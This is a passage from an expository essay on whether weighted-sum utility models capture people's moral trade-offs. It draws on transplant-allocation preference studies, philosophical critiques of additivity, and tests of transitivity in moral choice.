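Cousins and colleagues derive the additive score from a condition on choice probabilities called noninteractive compositionality. Suppose a patient has 10 years to gain and no dependents, and a respondent would choose someone with 10 more years over this patient 73% of the time, and someone with two dependents 83% of the time. The condition requires these two probabilities to determine how often the respondent would choose someone with both advantages. Under the logistic curve, they correspond to score gaps of 1.0 and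 1.6, which add up to 2.6 and give a probability of 93%. If the respondent stopped caring about years once a patient had dependents, the probability would stay at 83%, and no additive score could reproduce that pattern.

A weaker condition lets the researcher name certain features that may interact with the rest. The resulting model is a tree that sorts patients by those features, with a separate additive score at the end of each branch. One participant, identified with this kind of model, counted years of life only for patients without dependents. In the real kidney data, Cousins and colleagues allowed one interacting feature per participant and chose it by testing which worked best on held-back answers.

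### From curves to straight lines

An additive score is linear when the exchange rates between features are constant, which Keeney and Raiffa treat as something to check with the person whose preferences are being elicited. One way to check is to increase a feature by the same amount for both patients. Suppose A has waited three years and B has just joined the list, but B would gain more years of life. If both had waited five years longer, linear utility would leave the difference between their scores unchanged, so the probability of choosing A should stay the same. If the score is additive but each extra year of waiting adds less, A's advantage from waiting longer shrinks, because the difference between five and eight years counts for less than the difference between zero and three.

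Cousins and colleagues assume linearity rather than deriving it from simpler principles. They call this assumption "highly situational" and say that we should rarely be surprised when it fails. For their own kidney models, they require only that more of a given feature always helps or always hurts.

Statisticians also call some models with curves and interactions linear. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of columns of numbers, but we can compute those columns from the record however we like. For example, we could replace the number of dependents with three yes-or-no columns, for at least one, at least two and at least three, and give them weights of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The model is then no longer linear in the number of dependents, because the first dependent counts four times as much as the second, but it is still linear in its weights, and the same search finds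 them.

An interaction works the same way. We could add a column that equals the years gained for patients without dependents and zero for everyone else. We have to compute this column for each patient before taking the difference between the patients. Multiplying the difference in years by the difference in dependents would be a mistake, because swapping the patients reverses the sign of both differences and leaves their product unchanged. The extra term would then shift the prediction in the same direction whichever patient was listed first, which violates complementarity.

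So a report that a linear model fits people's choices supports fixed exchange rates only if the columns are the recorded features themselves.

### Do moral considerations add up?

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked a style of argument that moral philosophers often use. The best-known example is James Rachels's 1975 comparison of two men who each want their young cousin dead (recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds him already unconscious under the water and does nothing.

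1. The cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike.
4. Therefore killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and if typical killings are worse, other factors must explain it.

Kagan rejects the third premise because it relies on what he calls the Additive Assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. If that were true, switching from letting die to killing would change the total by the same amount in every case, so one pair of cases could show whether killing is worse. If factors interact, the switch might make a large difference in some cases but none in the case of Smith and Jones, whose malice may already make both acts about as bad as they could be.

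The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Kagan's objections. The first is that we can find another matched pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. The philosopher Philippa Foot's rescue cases are an example. A driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning. In one version, the driver leaves a sixth person to die because there is no time for a detour. In the other, a sixth person is trapped on the only road, and the driver runs them over. If a single pair were enough to show whether killing matters, this pair and the Smith and Jones pair would lead to opposite conclusions. Kagan's second objection is that nobody has explained why factors should add, when they could multiply or combine in some other way.

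Someone who believes in additivity can reply that one of the two intuitions is wrong. Hill argues this way about a similar clash in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, where the debate is over which intuition to explain away. A philosopher looking for the truth about killing can give this reply, but it is much less open to a researcher modelling what a respondent thinks, since the respondent's judgements are the data.

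Preference surveys rely on the same premise as Rachels. Researchers vary a feature, observe how choices change, and apply the resulting weight to patients who differ in many other ways. Keeling points out in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that this method of contrasting cases is one of the main attractions of the additive view.

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favours an act in one situation may be neutral in another and count against it in a third. The fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a related puzzle from Derek Parfit, who held that inequality is a bad feature of an outcome but does not make the outcome worse when it arises only because extra people exist.

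A weight that changes sign is a serious problem for a weighted sum. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) illustrates this with a view inspired by Kant, that happiness is good for the virtuous and bad for the vicious. Brown assigns a value to each of the four combinations of character and happiness.

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 points in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row, so no single weight can represent its effect. People could plausibly have preferences with this structure. For example, a respondent might think that a history of heavy drinking should count against a patient who still drinks, but in favour of one who has recovered through great effort.

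Keeling describes a case that no choice of weights can represent. A bomb goes off if exactly one of two switches is thrown. Two villains, one in London and one in Chicago, are each trying to reach a switch, and we ought to panic if exactly one succeeds. Suppose each villain adds a weight to the score if they succeed and subtracts it if they fail. The scores for "both succeed" and "neither succeeds" add up to zero. So do the scores for "only London" and "only Chicago", the two cases that call for panic. Because the two pairs have the same total, no threshold can put both scores from one pair above it and both from the other below it.

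Weighted sums also run into difficulty in more ordinary cases. In one of Keeling's examples, you should believe that a stranger in a pub is the secret agent you are meeting only if she has both a grey trenchcoat and a particular badge. In another, you should go into a shop if it sells baked beans or a purple scarf, the two things left on your list. Suppose each consideration counts as 1 when present and minus 1 when absent. The total is then 2 with both, 0 with one and minus 2 with neither. A total of 0 must be too low to justify the belief in the pub but high enough to justify going into the shop. Since the weights are the same in both examples, something else must account for the difference.

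A pairwise survey has no such threshold, because respondents only choose which patient comes first, but a similar problem arises. Suppose a respondent thinks that a patient deserves priority for having donated a kidney or for having a young child, and that meeting both conditions adds nothing. A donor with a child then ties with a donor without one, so the weight on having a child must be zero. The donor with a child also ties with a parent who never donated, so the weight on donation must be zero too. But the respondent puts either a donor or a parent ahead of a patient who is neither, and a weighted sum can't represent that preference if both weights are zero.

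### Three ways to rescue the sum

One reply is that these examples list the wrong features. Keeling credits Roger Crisp and others with distinguishing ultimate reasons from reasons that derive from them. We have reason to panic because the bomb will go off, and the villains matter only as causes of that. If additivity applies only to ultimate reasons, the bomb case is not a counterexample. For kidneys, this would mean replacing time waited with whatever the respondent thinks it stands for, such as suffering on dialysis. This replacement is often a good idea in survey design. But Keeling notes that without an agreed list of ultimate reasons, a defender can always say that a troublesome feature isn't on it, which makes the additive view very hard to test.

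Brown shows that we can express any values for complete outcomes as sums by redescribing the outcomes, if we are free to choose the parts. Brown's method counts what an outcome rules out. For the Kantian table, it gives the following parts.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

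A virtuous, happy person satisfies the last three descriptions, for a total of 6. A vicious, happy person satisfies the first three, for a total of 0. The sums are right only because we worked backwards from the totals. Brown accepts this and concludes that additivity, understood as a claim about the totals alone, places no restriction on them. This is a considerable problem for a survey, because four outcomes now need four numbers, as many as if we had scored each outcome directly. We would also have to know the value of an unfamiliar outcome before we could score it, when the purpose of the model was to predict such cases.

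Another reply keeps the original features and adds interactions. In the Kantian example, one extra column for "virtuous and happy" is enough, and the fitted weights would show the reversal. The number of possible columns grows quickly with more features. The eight features in the largest kidney study form 28 pairs, so a model with every pairwise product has 36 weights to learn from the 60 answers in a session. Allowing products of three or more features raises the total to 255. Researchers have to decide in advance which interactions to include, and a thoroughgoing holist would say that no list is complete. With interactions, the value of a dependent also varies with the patient's other features. That may describe the respondent's view accurately, but it is harder for them to check.

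The third reply is to change the scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose a respondent ranks patients by expected benefit, calculated as the years a transplant would add times its chance of success. A patient who would gain 20 years with a 50% chance of success has an expected benefit of 10 years, and one who would gain 12 years with a 90% chance has 10.8. The natural logarithms of these benefits are 2.30 and 2.38, so the order is the same, and each is the sum of a term for years and a term for the chance of success. This answers Kagan's question about multiplication, at least when all the factors are positive.

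Changing the scale never changes the order of the patients, however, so it can't help with Kant's view or with the driver cases, where a factor has opposite effects or no effect in some contexts. The new score is additive but not linear, since an extra year now counts for less the more years a patient already stands to gain. The scale also affects the predictions when answers are noisy. If we double the years for both patients, the gap between their expected benefits doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, while the gap between the logarithms stays the same, so only the original scale predicts more consistent answers to the new question. A researcher who picks a scale just to make the features additive may therefore get the probabilities wrong.

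### Strict priorities and values people refuse to trade

Some people refuse to make any trade-offs on certain considerations. *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (Kagan, 1992) describes the common belief that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save two others. This prohibition may have a finite threshold. Some would set it as low as five lives, while others would accept killing only to avoid something like nuclear war. A weighted sum can represent a finite threshold. For example, a fixed penalty for killing equal to 4.5 lives saved would justify killing to save five people but not four. Absolutists set the threshold at infinity, which no finite penalty can represent.

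Lexical priority is a similar idea for rankings. It is named after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Kagan's example is the principle that the worst-off person's welfare comes first and everyone else's only breaks ties. Someone applies the same kind of rule if they always favour the patient with more dependents and consider years gained only when the patients have the same number of dependents.

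If both features vary continuously, no score, linear or otherwise, can represent a lexical ranking. Each level of the top feature would need its own range of scores, because patients at that level can still differ on the second feature, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would therefore contain a different fraction. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so there cannot be a separate range for every level. Debreu's continuity condition excludes such rankings.

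On a finite grid, however, a weighted sum can represent a strict priority ordering. Suppose a survey rates patients 0, 1 or 2 on each of four features, and a respondent applies the features in strict order. With weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1, a patient rated 2, 0, 1, 2 scores 54 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 59. A patient rated 1, 2, 2, 2 scores 27 + 18 + 6 + 2 = 53 and comes second, despite being ahead or level on everything except the top feature. This always works because the lower three features can contribute at most 18 + 6 + 2 = 26 points, which is less than one step on the top feature. The last two can contribute at most 8, which is less than one step on the second. The 81 possible patients get different scores, from 0 to 80, and these scores reproduce the respondent's choice in all 3,240 pairs.

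This respondent decided most pairs by looking at a single feature and never weighed features against each other. Choices that fit a linear model perfectly therefore do not prove that a person adds up considerations.

The linear score and the strict order can disagree outside the original range. If a new patient scores 4 on the second feature, the linear model gives them 36 points for it, more than the 27 for one step on the top feature, but the respondent would still decide by the top feature alone. These weights may also be hard to learn in practice. Under Bradley-Terry, a 1-point gap gives the higher-scoring patient a 73% chance of being chosen, but this respondent is certain even when patients differ by only one step on the last feature. Predicting that choice with 99% confidence would require multiplying all the weights by about five, making the largest 135, and the usual penalty on large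 weights discourages this.

Psychologists use the term protected values for things that people say they would not give up for any amount of something else. A respondent might insist that a past kidney donor goes first no matter how many years another patient would gain. If patients in the survey can gain at most 25 years, a weight worth just over 25 years or a finite threshold of 30 years would produce the same answers. The answers therefore don't show whether the respondent would refuse every trade or only places a large finite weight on the donation. The difference matters if a system later applies the weight to larger stakes, such as a choice that affects several patients at once. Someone with two protected values may be unable to choose when those values conflict. Their ranking is then incomplete and fails even the weakest condition for a score.

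### Why researchers assume linearity anyway

One practical reason to start with a weighted sum is that more general preferences can take too many questions to learn. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) make this case precisely in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people to compare whole heart allocation policies by their results on six objectives, such as years of life gained per donor and survival on the waiting list.

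Suppose we assume only that utility is monotone, so that doing better on an objective never makes a policy worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest combined utility for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Their proof considers policies that do equally well on exactly half of the objectives and score zero on the rest. There are 20 such policies with six objectives and 184,756 with twenty. Each person finds some of them acceptable and the others worthless, in no particular pattern. Finding the best policy requires knowing whether any is acceptable to both people, which in the worst case takes an amount of information proportional to the number of these policies. If people can answer each question only with "A", "B" or "too close to call", each answer provides at most 1.6 bits, so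 the number of questions also grows exponentially.

Linear utilities are far cheaper to learn. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of objectives, and they cite an algorithm by Ge and others that comes close to this minimum. The reasoning behind the minimum is a matter of counting. If we want to know the weights to within an error ε, there are roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ distinguishable sets of weights for d objectives. A question with three possible answers can at best cut the candidates to a third, so we need about

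$$(d-1)\log_3(1/\varepsilon)$$

questions, ignoring constants. With six objectives and an error of 0.05, that is about 14. With twelve objectives it is about 30.

The 26 people who completed the heart study answered 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Those who gave up did so after about eight, so a method that needed hundreds of answers would lose most of its participants. Linear utilities are also easy to combine, because the average of several people's linear scores is a linear score with the average of their weights.

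The exponential result is weaker support for linearity than it may seem, because it concerns the worst case and an exact optimum, and relies on people whose all-or-nothing preferences follow no pattern. It shows that we have to assume something beyond monotonicity, but many such assumptions are weaker than linearity. An additive score with five steps per objective has 30 numbers to learn instead of six, which is more work but far from exponential. A few well-chosen interactions would add a few more. Whether these additions are worth the extra questions depends on how often people's choices depart from a linear score. To check this, Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten further random questions, and the fitted linear models predicted most of the answers.

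## How well do linear models predict people's moral choices?

A linear model fitted to one person's choices between kidney patients predicts about nine in ten of that person's other choices, and more flexible models are barely more accurate. In interviews, though, many people describe rules that a linear model can't represent. Both findings can be true because a model can misrepresent someone's trade-offs and still correctly predict which patient they choose in most pairs.

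### Choices between kidney patients

Cousins and colleagues used the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected over ten days from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They dropped any session in which someone failed an attention check. They also dropped the questions that participants saw repeatedly, keeping only randomly drawn pairs. This left about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. Because moral views vary so much, they fitted a separate model to each person. They trained each model on a random 70% of the person's answers and tested it on the other 30%, using 20 random splits.

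The table gives the average share of held-back choices that each kind of model predicted correctly. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and a random forest combines many such trees. The last column covers simulated people whose decision rules the researchers wrote.

| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Five simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
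| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Additive curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

In predicting real people's choices, the linear model was as accurate as the best alternative in one study and one percentage point less accurate in the other. Each participant in the larger study had about 99 answers held back for testing, so one point is about one answer per person. Accuracy varied much more between participants, with a standard deviation of five or six points.

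Additive curves did worse than straight lines, even though a straight line is one of the curves they can take, because the model has to learn the shape of each curve from 230 to 270 answers, and some of what it learns is noise. The trees and the neural network were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn from the data that swapping the two patients should swap the prediction. Cousins and colleagues guaranteed this for the linear model by giving it the differences between the patients. The scores in the table therefore partly reflect how efficiently each method learns from a few hundred answers, so a low score for a flexible model is only weak evidence that people's preferences are linear.

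### Editing the features first

The two-stage model is meant to predict choices in a way that is closer to how people make them. In the first stage, the model edits each feature of each patient. It might ignore the feature, leave it unchanged, reduce it to a threshold such as "any dependents or none", or make each further unit count for less. The edit can depend on one other feature of the same patient, and more of a feature must always help or always hurt. In the second stage, the model combines the edited values and compares the patients. This is the additive form with limited interactions that the factoring theorems describe.

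The participant described earlier, who treated dependents almost as a yes-or-no matter and counted years of life only for patients without dependents, came from the smaller study. Cousins and colleagues call this person P4. The linear model missed both patterns, but it correctly showed that dependents and alcohol mattered most to P4 and that past crimes hardly mattered. It also predicted P4's choices almost as well as the two-stage model did. A decision tree found both patterns, so it described P4's apparent decision process better than the linear model did, but it predicted only 70% of the choices, against 76% for the linear model.

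Because nobody knows the true process behind real participants' choices, Cousins and colleagues simulated five people who used rules taken from interviews, and generated 1,000 choices for each. The first, DM1, gives a patient one point for having more years to gain than the other patient, one for having any dependents, and one for having waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and chooses the patient who comes out ahead. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds and predicted 76% of DM1's choices, while the linear model recovered neither threshold and predicted 74%.

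Both figures are low mainly because of the noise. When one patient leads by a point, DM1 picks that patient only 84% of the time, and when the points are tied, it chooses at random. Another simulated person puts patients with dependents first and considers years gained only to break ties. None of the five used a weighted sum of the recorded features, but the linear model predicted 85% of their choices on average.

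The two-stage model beat the linear one for four of the five. The exception was DM5, who chooses the patient ahead on more features. This tallying can produce a circular ranking, so no model that gives each patient a separate score can fully represent it, however it edits the features. When Cousins and colleagues trained the two-stage model on samples of 10 to 100 answers, it also needed fewer answers to become accurate, and its advantage was greatest for the simulated people. Needing fewer answers could matter more in practice than final accuracy, because few surveys collect 300 answers from each person.

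### How people explain their choices

The simulated people's rules come from interviews by Keswani and colleagues with twenty members of the American public, recruited in 2024. Ten of the twenty described thresholds or other nonlinear ways of using a feature. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Four counted time on the waiting list mainly when it fell between five and ten years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Someone with this rule could decide a case on the difference between four years and seven but would give little weight to the difference between one and four.

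When a choice was hard, eight interviewees decided by a single feature, usually after dismissing others as irrelevant or too similar between the patients to matter. Four others gave the patients points. One of them counted three advantages for patient A and two for patient B, then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life, which made the method close to a weighted sum, and chose A. In the next comparison the points were tied, and the same person decided by the most important feature.

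Several interviewees also gave the same feature different weight in different comparisons. One gave waiting time more weight in a comparison where the patients were closer in dependents and years gained. Another considered dependents only if the years gained were close. Keswani and colleagues argue that a linear model cannot account for these shifts because its weights are fixed and independent.

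Fixed weights can produce much of the same behaviour, so this point is easy to overstate. Suppose a year of waiting is worth 2 points, and A has waited two years longer than B. If B is ahead by 20 points on everything else, A's 4 extra points for waiting don't change the choice. If they are tied on everything else, those 4 points decide it. Someone using these weights could truthfully report that waiting time mattered more in the second case.

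Thresholds are stronger evidence against linear utility, because they make the same difference in a feature count for more at some levels than at others. The view mentioned earlier, that child dependents matter only when the children or the patient are young, is also stronger evidence. A rule that ignores small differences is a problem for the two-stage model too, because whether a difference is small depends on both patients, and the model edits each patient's features independently of the other's.

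The interviews are better evidence about how people handle hard cases than about how often a linear model would fail. Each person made only three choices. The researchers built the first around a conflict between features the person cared about, and picked the other two because participants in the earlier study had often changed their answers to them. When every feature an interviewee cared about favoured the same patient, the choice was quick, and nearly any sensible model would have predicted it. Keswani and colleagues don't think a list of rules is the solution either, because covering every situation might take an unworkable number of rules, and each person might need a different list.

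### Choices between transplant systems

Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking about pairs of patients at all. They argue that asking people how to rank patients confuses means with ends, because the aim is to learn what the transplant system should achieve. In their heart study, participants compared the yearly results of two hypothetical allocation policies and answered "A", "B" or "too close to call". The table shows one such question and the average weights the study found.

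| Result | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
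| Miles travelled per heart | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

The model first converts each result to a scale from 0 to 1 (years of life gained, for example, originally range from 5 to 22) and then applies the weights. With the average weights, option B scores 0.08 higher, almost entirely because of its higher survival rate.

Each of the 26 participants answered ten test questions after the algorithm had learned their weights. The linear models matched 75.8% of these 260 answers. An answer of "too close to call" counted as a match only if the model's two scores were equal, which is very unlikely. Without the 12 "too close to call" answers, accuracy was 80.0%.

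Zilberstein and colleagues also report 91.2% when they accept an error of up to 0.1 in the difference between the scores. This allowance is so generous that, in the question above, the model's prediction would count as correct whichever option someone with the average weights chose.

The researchers then tested whether language models could do better, since they can use a threshold or a strict priority that a participant describes in words. For the 13 participants who had explained at least one of their choices, the linear models correctly predicted 82.3% of the test answers. Three language models were given each person's earlier answers and explanations, and the best of them, GPT-6 Luna, predicted 73.1%. It reached 79.2% when it also received the person's linear weights and the linear model's prediction. A hybrid that consulted the language model only when the linear scores were close reached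 at most 77.7%.

This is some evidence that nonlinear rules seldom decided these choices, because the language models were instructed to look for such rules in what people had written. It isn't strong evidence, because the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of the 130 answers that thirteen people gave to test questions, and the other two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, were small. Fitting curves or interactions to the same answers would have been a more direct test, but the study compared the linear model only with language models.

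The sample is also a limitation. Accuracy varied enough between participants that a 95% confidence interval for the 75.8% figure runs from about 69% to 82%. Zilberstein and colleagues recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 participants had doctorates. The analysis excludes another 22 people who started the survey but didn't finish it. If some of them quit because they found the trade-offs impossible to make, the results overstate how well linear utility fits people in general.

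Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. They trained it on records of American donors and patients from January to March 2019 and tested it on a simulation of the rest of that year. The policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for the existing American rules.

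This comparison measures policies by the elicited utility itself. The 95% therefore shows that the policy maximises that utility well, but it could have been just as high if the weights had misrepresented what participants wanted. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years reached 92% without using the survey.

A better argument for the new policy barely depends on linear utility. The policy beat the existing rules on five of the six objectives, including years of life gained per donor, which rose from 4.5 to 10.1. It did worse only on distance, with hearts travelling 731 miles on average instead of 610. Anyone who wants better results on the other five objectives and doesn't mind the extra travel should prefer the new policy, whatever the shape of their utility function.

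### Why a wrong model can predict well

Many pairs of patients are easy to choose between because one patient is better on at least one feature and worse on none. In the smaller kidney study, each of the four features had three levels. If we draw two patients at random, the chance that A is at least as good as B is 2/3 on any one feature and (2/3)⁴, or 16/81, on all four. We subtract 1/81 for identical patients and double the result to include the pairs where B is better, which gives 30/81, or about 37% of pairs.

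$$2 \times \left(\frac{16}{81} - \frac{1}{81}\right) = \frac{30}{81} \approx 37\%$$

In 37% of random pairs, one patient is better on some features and worse on none. Every model that gets the direction of each feature right will make the same prediction for these pairs, whether it is linear, curved or based on thresholds. If the linear model predicted all of them correctly, its 90% overall accuracy would mean about 84% accuracy on the pairs that involve a trade-off. For a respondent who cares about only two features, the share of pairs without a trade-off rises to 67%.

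The heart study has no easy pairs of this kind. Its algorithm builds each option so that the squares of its six scaled results add up to 1, so one option can't be better than another on one objective without being worse on a different one. This may partly explain why linear models predicted 76% to 80% of the choices there, compared with about 90% in the kidney studies, although the people, the subject and the number of answers also differed.

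A linear model can also do well on pairs that involve a trade-off. Suppose patients differ only in dependents (none, one or two) and in decades of life gained (one, two or three). A respondent thinks that having any dependents is worth 1.5 decades and doesn't care how many there are. The nine possible patients form 36 pairs, of which three are ties. A linear model that values every dependent at 0.9 decades predicts 31 of the other 33 choices correctly. It is wrong only in the two pairs where one patient has one dependent and the other has none but would gain one more decade. The model undervalues the first dependent and overvalues the second, but these errors rarely change the predicted choice. The same model would be much less accurate for a hospital that often had to choose between patients like the ones in those two pairs.

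A linear model can predict well even if its weights aren't very good. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes calls a linear model proper if its weights are the best possible ones for predicting some outcome, such as a graduate student's grades, and improper if its weights are chosen some other way. Dawes presents evidence that improper models still predict such outcomes better than expert intuition does, and that giving every feature the same weight works quite well. Dawes's earlier *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) makes a similar case for random weights.

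A moral survey has no outcome like grades to check against, because the thing to predict is the person's own choice. So these results don't show that a linear model makes better moral judgements than people do. But they suggest that models with quite different weights can agree on most cases, and we can calculate how often. Suppose there are d unrelated features, each with the same bell-curve distribution. The correlation between a person's score, with weights w, and a score with equal weights is

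$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

and the two scores favour the same option in a share $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of random pairs. If a person's weights on four features are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 0.91 and the scores agree on 87% of pairs. The equal-weight model is wrong by a factor of four about how the first feature trades off against the last, and it still predicts nearly nine in ten choices. High accuracy on random pairs is therefore weak evidence that the exchange rates are right.

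### Where linear models fit badly

Linear utility looks less plausible when the number of people at stake varies widely. Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, describe an experiment by Cohen and Ahn (2016), who asked people how much they personally valued various items and groups, such as five people. Cohen and Ahn then used these values to predict which of two groups a person would save. A group's size had a relatively small effect on its value. Cohen, Cromley and Freda (2021), in *Psychological value theory*, likewise conclude that the perceived value of human lives depends heavily on who the people are and very little on how many there are.

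If value were proportional to numbers, a hundred lives would be worth twenty times as much as five. A small effect of numbers rules that out, but the effect could still be linear with a low weight. Engelmann and Waldmann's own experiment is more informative about the shape of the relationship. They asked 432 people to rate how justified an action was when it killed 10 people, animals or plants as a side effect and helped 1, 5, 20 or 100 others. When the action saved the others from death, ratings were significantly higher for saving 20 than for saving 1, but ratings for saving 100 were not significantly higher than for saving 20. If each life added the same value, the increase from 20 to 100 should have been about four times as large as the increase from 1 to 20.

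We would expect this if each extra life counts for less, though ratings from 1 to 10 can also level off because they cannot go above 10. Whether the action saved lives or only improved them mattered much more than the number of people who benefited, so a survey that recorded only that number would miss the most important consideration.

In the smaller kidney study, patients had at most two dependents. Over such a short range, a curve and a straight line can give almost the same predictions, so a linear model may fit those answers well and still be far off for a decision that affects a hundred people.

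One response to a poor fit is to add features to the model. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is linear in a chosen set of features, and they add features to allow for curves and interactions.

Complicated dilemmas can have too many interactions to include in a model. According to *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a straightforward coding of the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas yields more than 11,000 three-way interactions, far too many to estimate from one person's answers. A researcher has to guess which few to include, and a linear model with the wrong ones could still fit badly.

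## Do moral choices follow one consistent ranking?

Adding curves or interactions to a linear model helps only if the person's choices follow a consistent ranking. Someone who chooses patient A over B, B over C, and C over A has no such ranking, so no model that gives each patient a single score, whether a weighted sum or a neural network, can reproduce all three choices.

The tallying shortcut produced such a cycle with the patients rated (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1), but trios like this are uncommon. If patients never tie on a feature and every order is equally likely, tallying three features gives a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible arrangements, or about 6%. This is the same arithmetic as Condorcet's paradox in voting theory, with features in place of voters. A researcher could therefore find few cycles in a survey of random pairs even if the person answering used tallying every time.

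### Why cycles are hard to establish

A single cycle is weak evidence against a consistent ranking, because people make mistakes. Three patients form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of answers, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that fit a ranking. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would therefore look consistent 75% of the time. Someone with a firm ranking who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time would produce a cycle in 9% of trios. This happens if their only mistake is on the pair of top and bottom patients (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or if they get that pair right and both of the others wrong (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1). Five patients form ten trios, so we should expect about one cycle from this person.

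Counting cycles is therefore a poor test of transitivity. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* sorted people by a numerical index of intransitivity. In a commentary on the paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued that the index had no basis in a model of how people choose, and reclassified the participants using two established definitions of transitivity that allow for noise.

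Both definitions concern choice probabilities, so a researcher has to ask the same question many times. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants chose from each of ten pairs 15 times. The choices concerned art, brands and gambles rather than morality. Participants with damage to part of the frontal lobe often changed their answers, but their choice probabilities still fit a transitive pattern, so instability alone does not show that a person lacks a ranking. Even 15 repetitions leave considerable doubt, since someone who chooses A 60% of the time still has about a one in five chance of choosing B in most of the 15 answers.

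### Rankings that allow for noise

In the weak utility model, a person has one fixed ranking and picks the higher-ranked option of any pair more than half the time. They may make many mistakes, and more on some pairs than others. The model fails only if the person's majority choices form a cycle.

In the general random utility model, the ranking can change from one answer to the next, but every answer follows some transitive ranking. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of all the rankings that put A higher. This limits the possible combinations of choice probabilities among any three options.

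$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

Suppose A is above B in 90% of a person's rankings, and B is above C in 90%. Both must hold in at least 80% of the rankings, so the person should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Someone who chose A over C only 60% of the time would break this limit but could still fit the weak utility model. According to *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, limits of this kind are the only test needed for up to five options.

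The opposite can also happen, as when a respondent decides each question by a single feature picked at random. Take the three patients from the tallying example. Their order is A, B, C by years gained, C, A, B by number of dependents, and B, C, A by time waited. Each of the respondent's choices follows one of these rankings, but they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability two-thirds each, so their majority choices form a cycle. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which applies both tests to language models, points out that passing one does not guarantee passing the other.

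Someone who tallies and makes a mistake 10% of the time fails both tests, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 is 1.7. If they make a mistake a third of the time, their choice probabilities are exactly those of the respondent who picks a feature at random. No number of answers to these three questions could then distinguish the two, even though the respondent who picks a feature at random always has a ranking and the one who tallies never does.

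The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both weak utility and random utility, but it is much more restrictive because it also fixes how the probabilities combine. A person's choices can satisfy either condition and still fit the model badly.

### What people's moral choices show

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tests the weak utility and random utility models on the moral choices of 28 people, analysing each person separately. Everyone's answers were consistent with both models. A stricter version of the weak utility model, which tightly limited the rate of mistakes, did poorly, so these people were not following a single ranking with only occasional mistakes. A Bayesian comparison favoured random utility. If that is right, at least some of the noise is in people's views, not just in how they report them, and a single set of weights would average over several rankings.

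The result supports fitting a score, but it is weaker evidence than "everyone was consistent" suggests. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would usually pass both tests, because their choices would look like those of a person for whom all rankings were equally likely. With three options, three-quarters of all possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy the weak utility model, and two-thirds satisfy random utility. The tests get harder as options are added, and with five options only about 12% of combinations satisfy the weak utility model. The sample is also small. Even if the tests always detected circular preferences, finding none in 28 randomly chosen people would be compatible with as many as one person in ten having them.

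### Coherent judgements that are not linear

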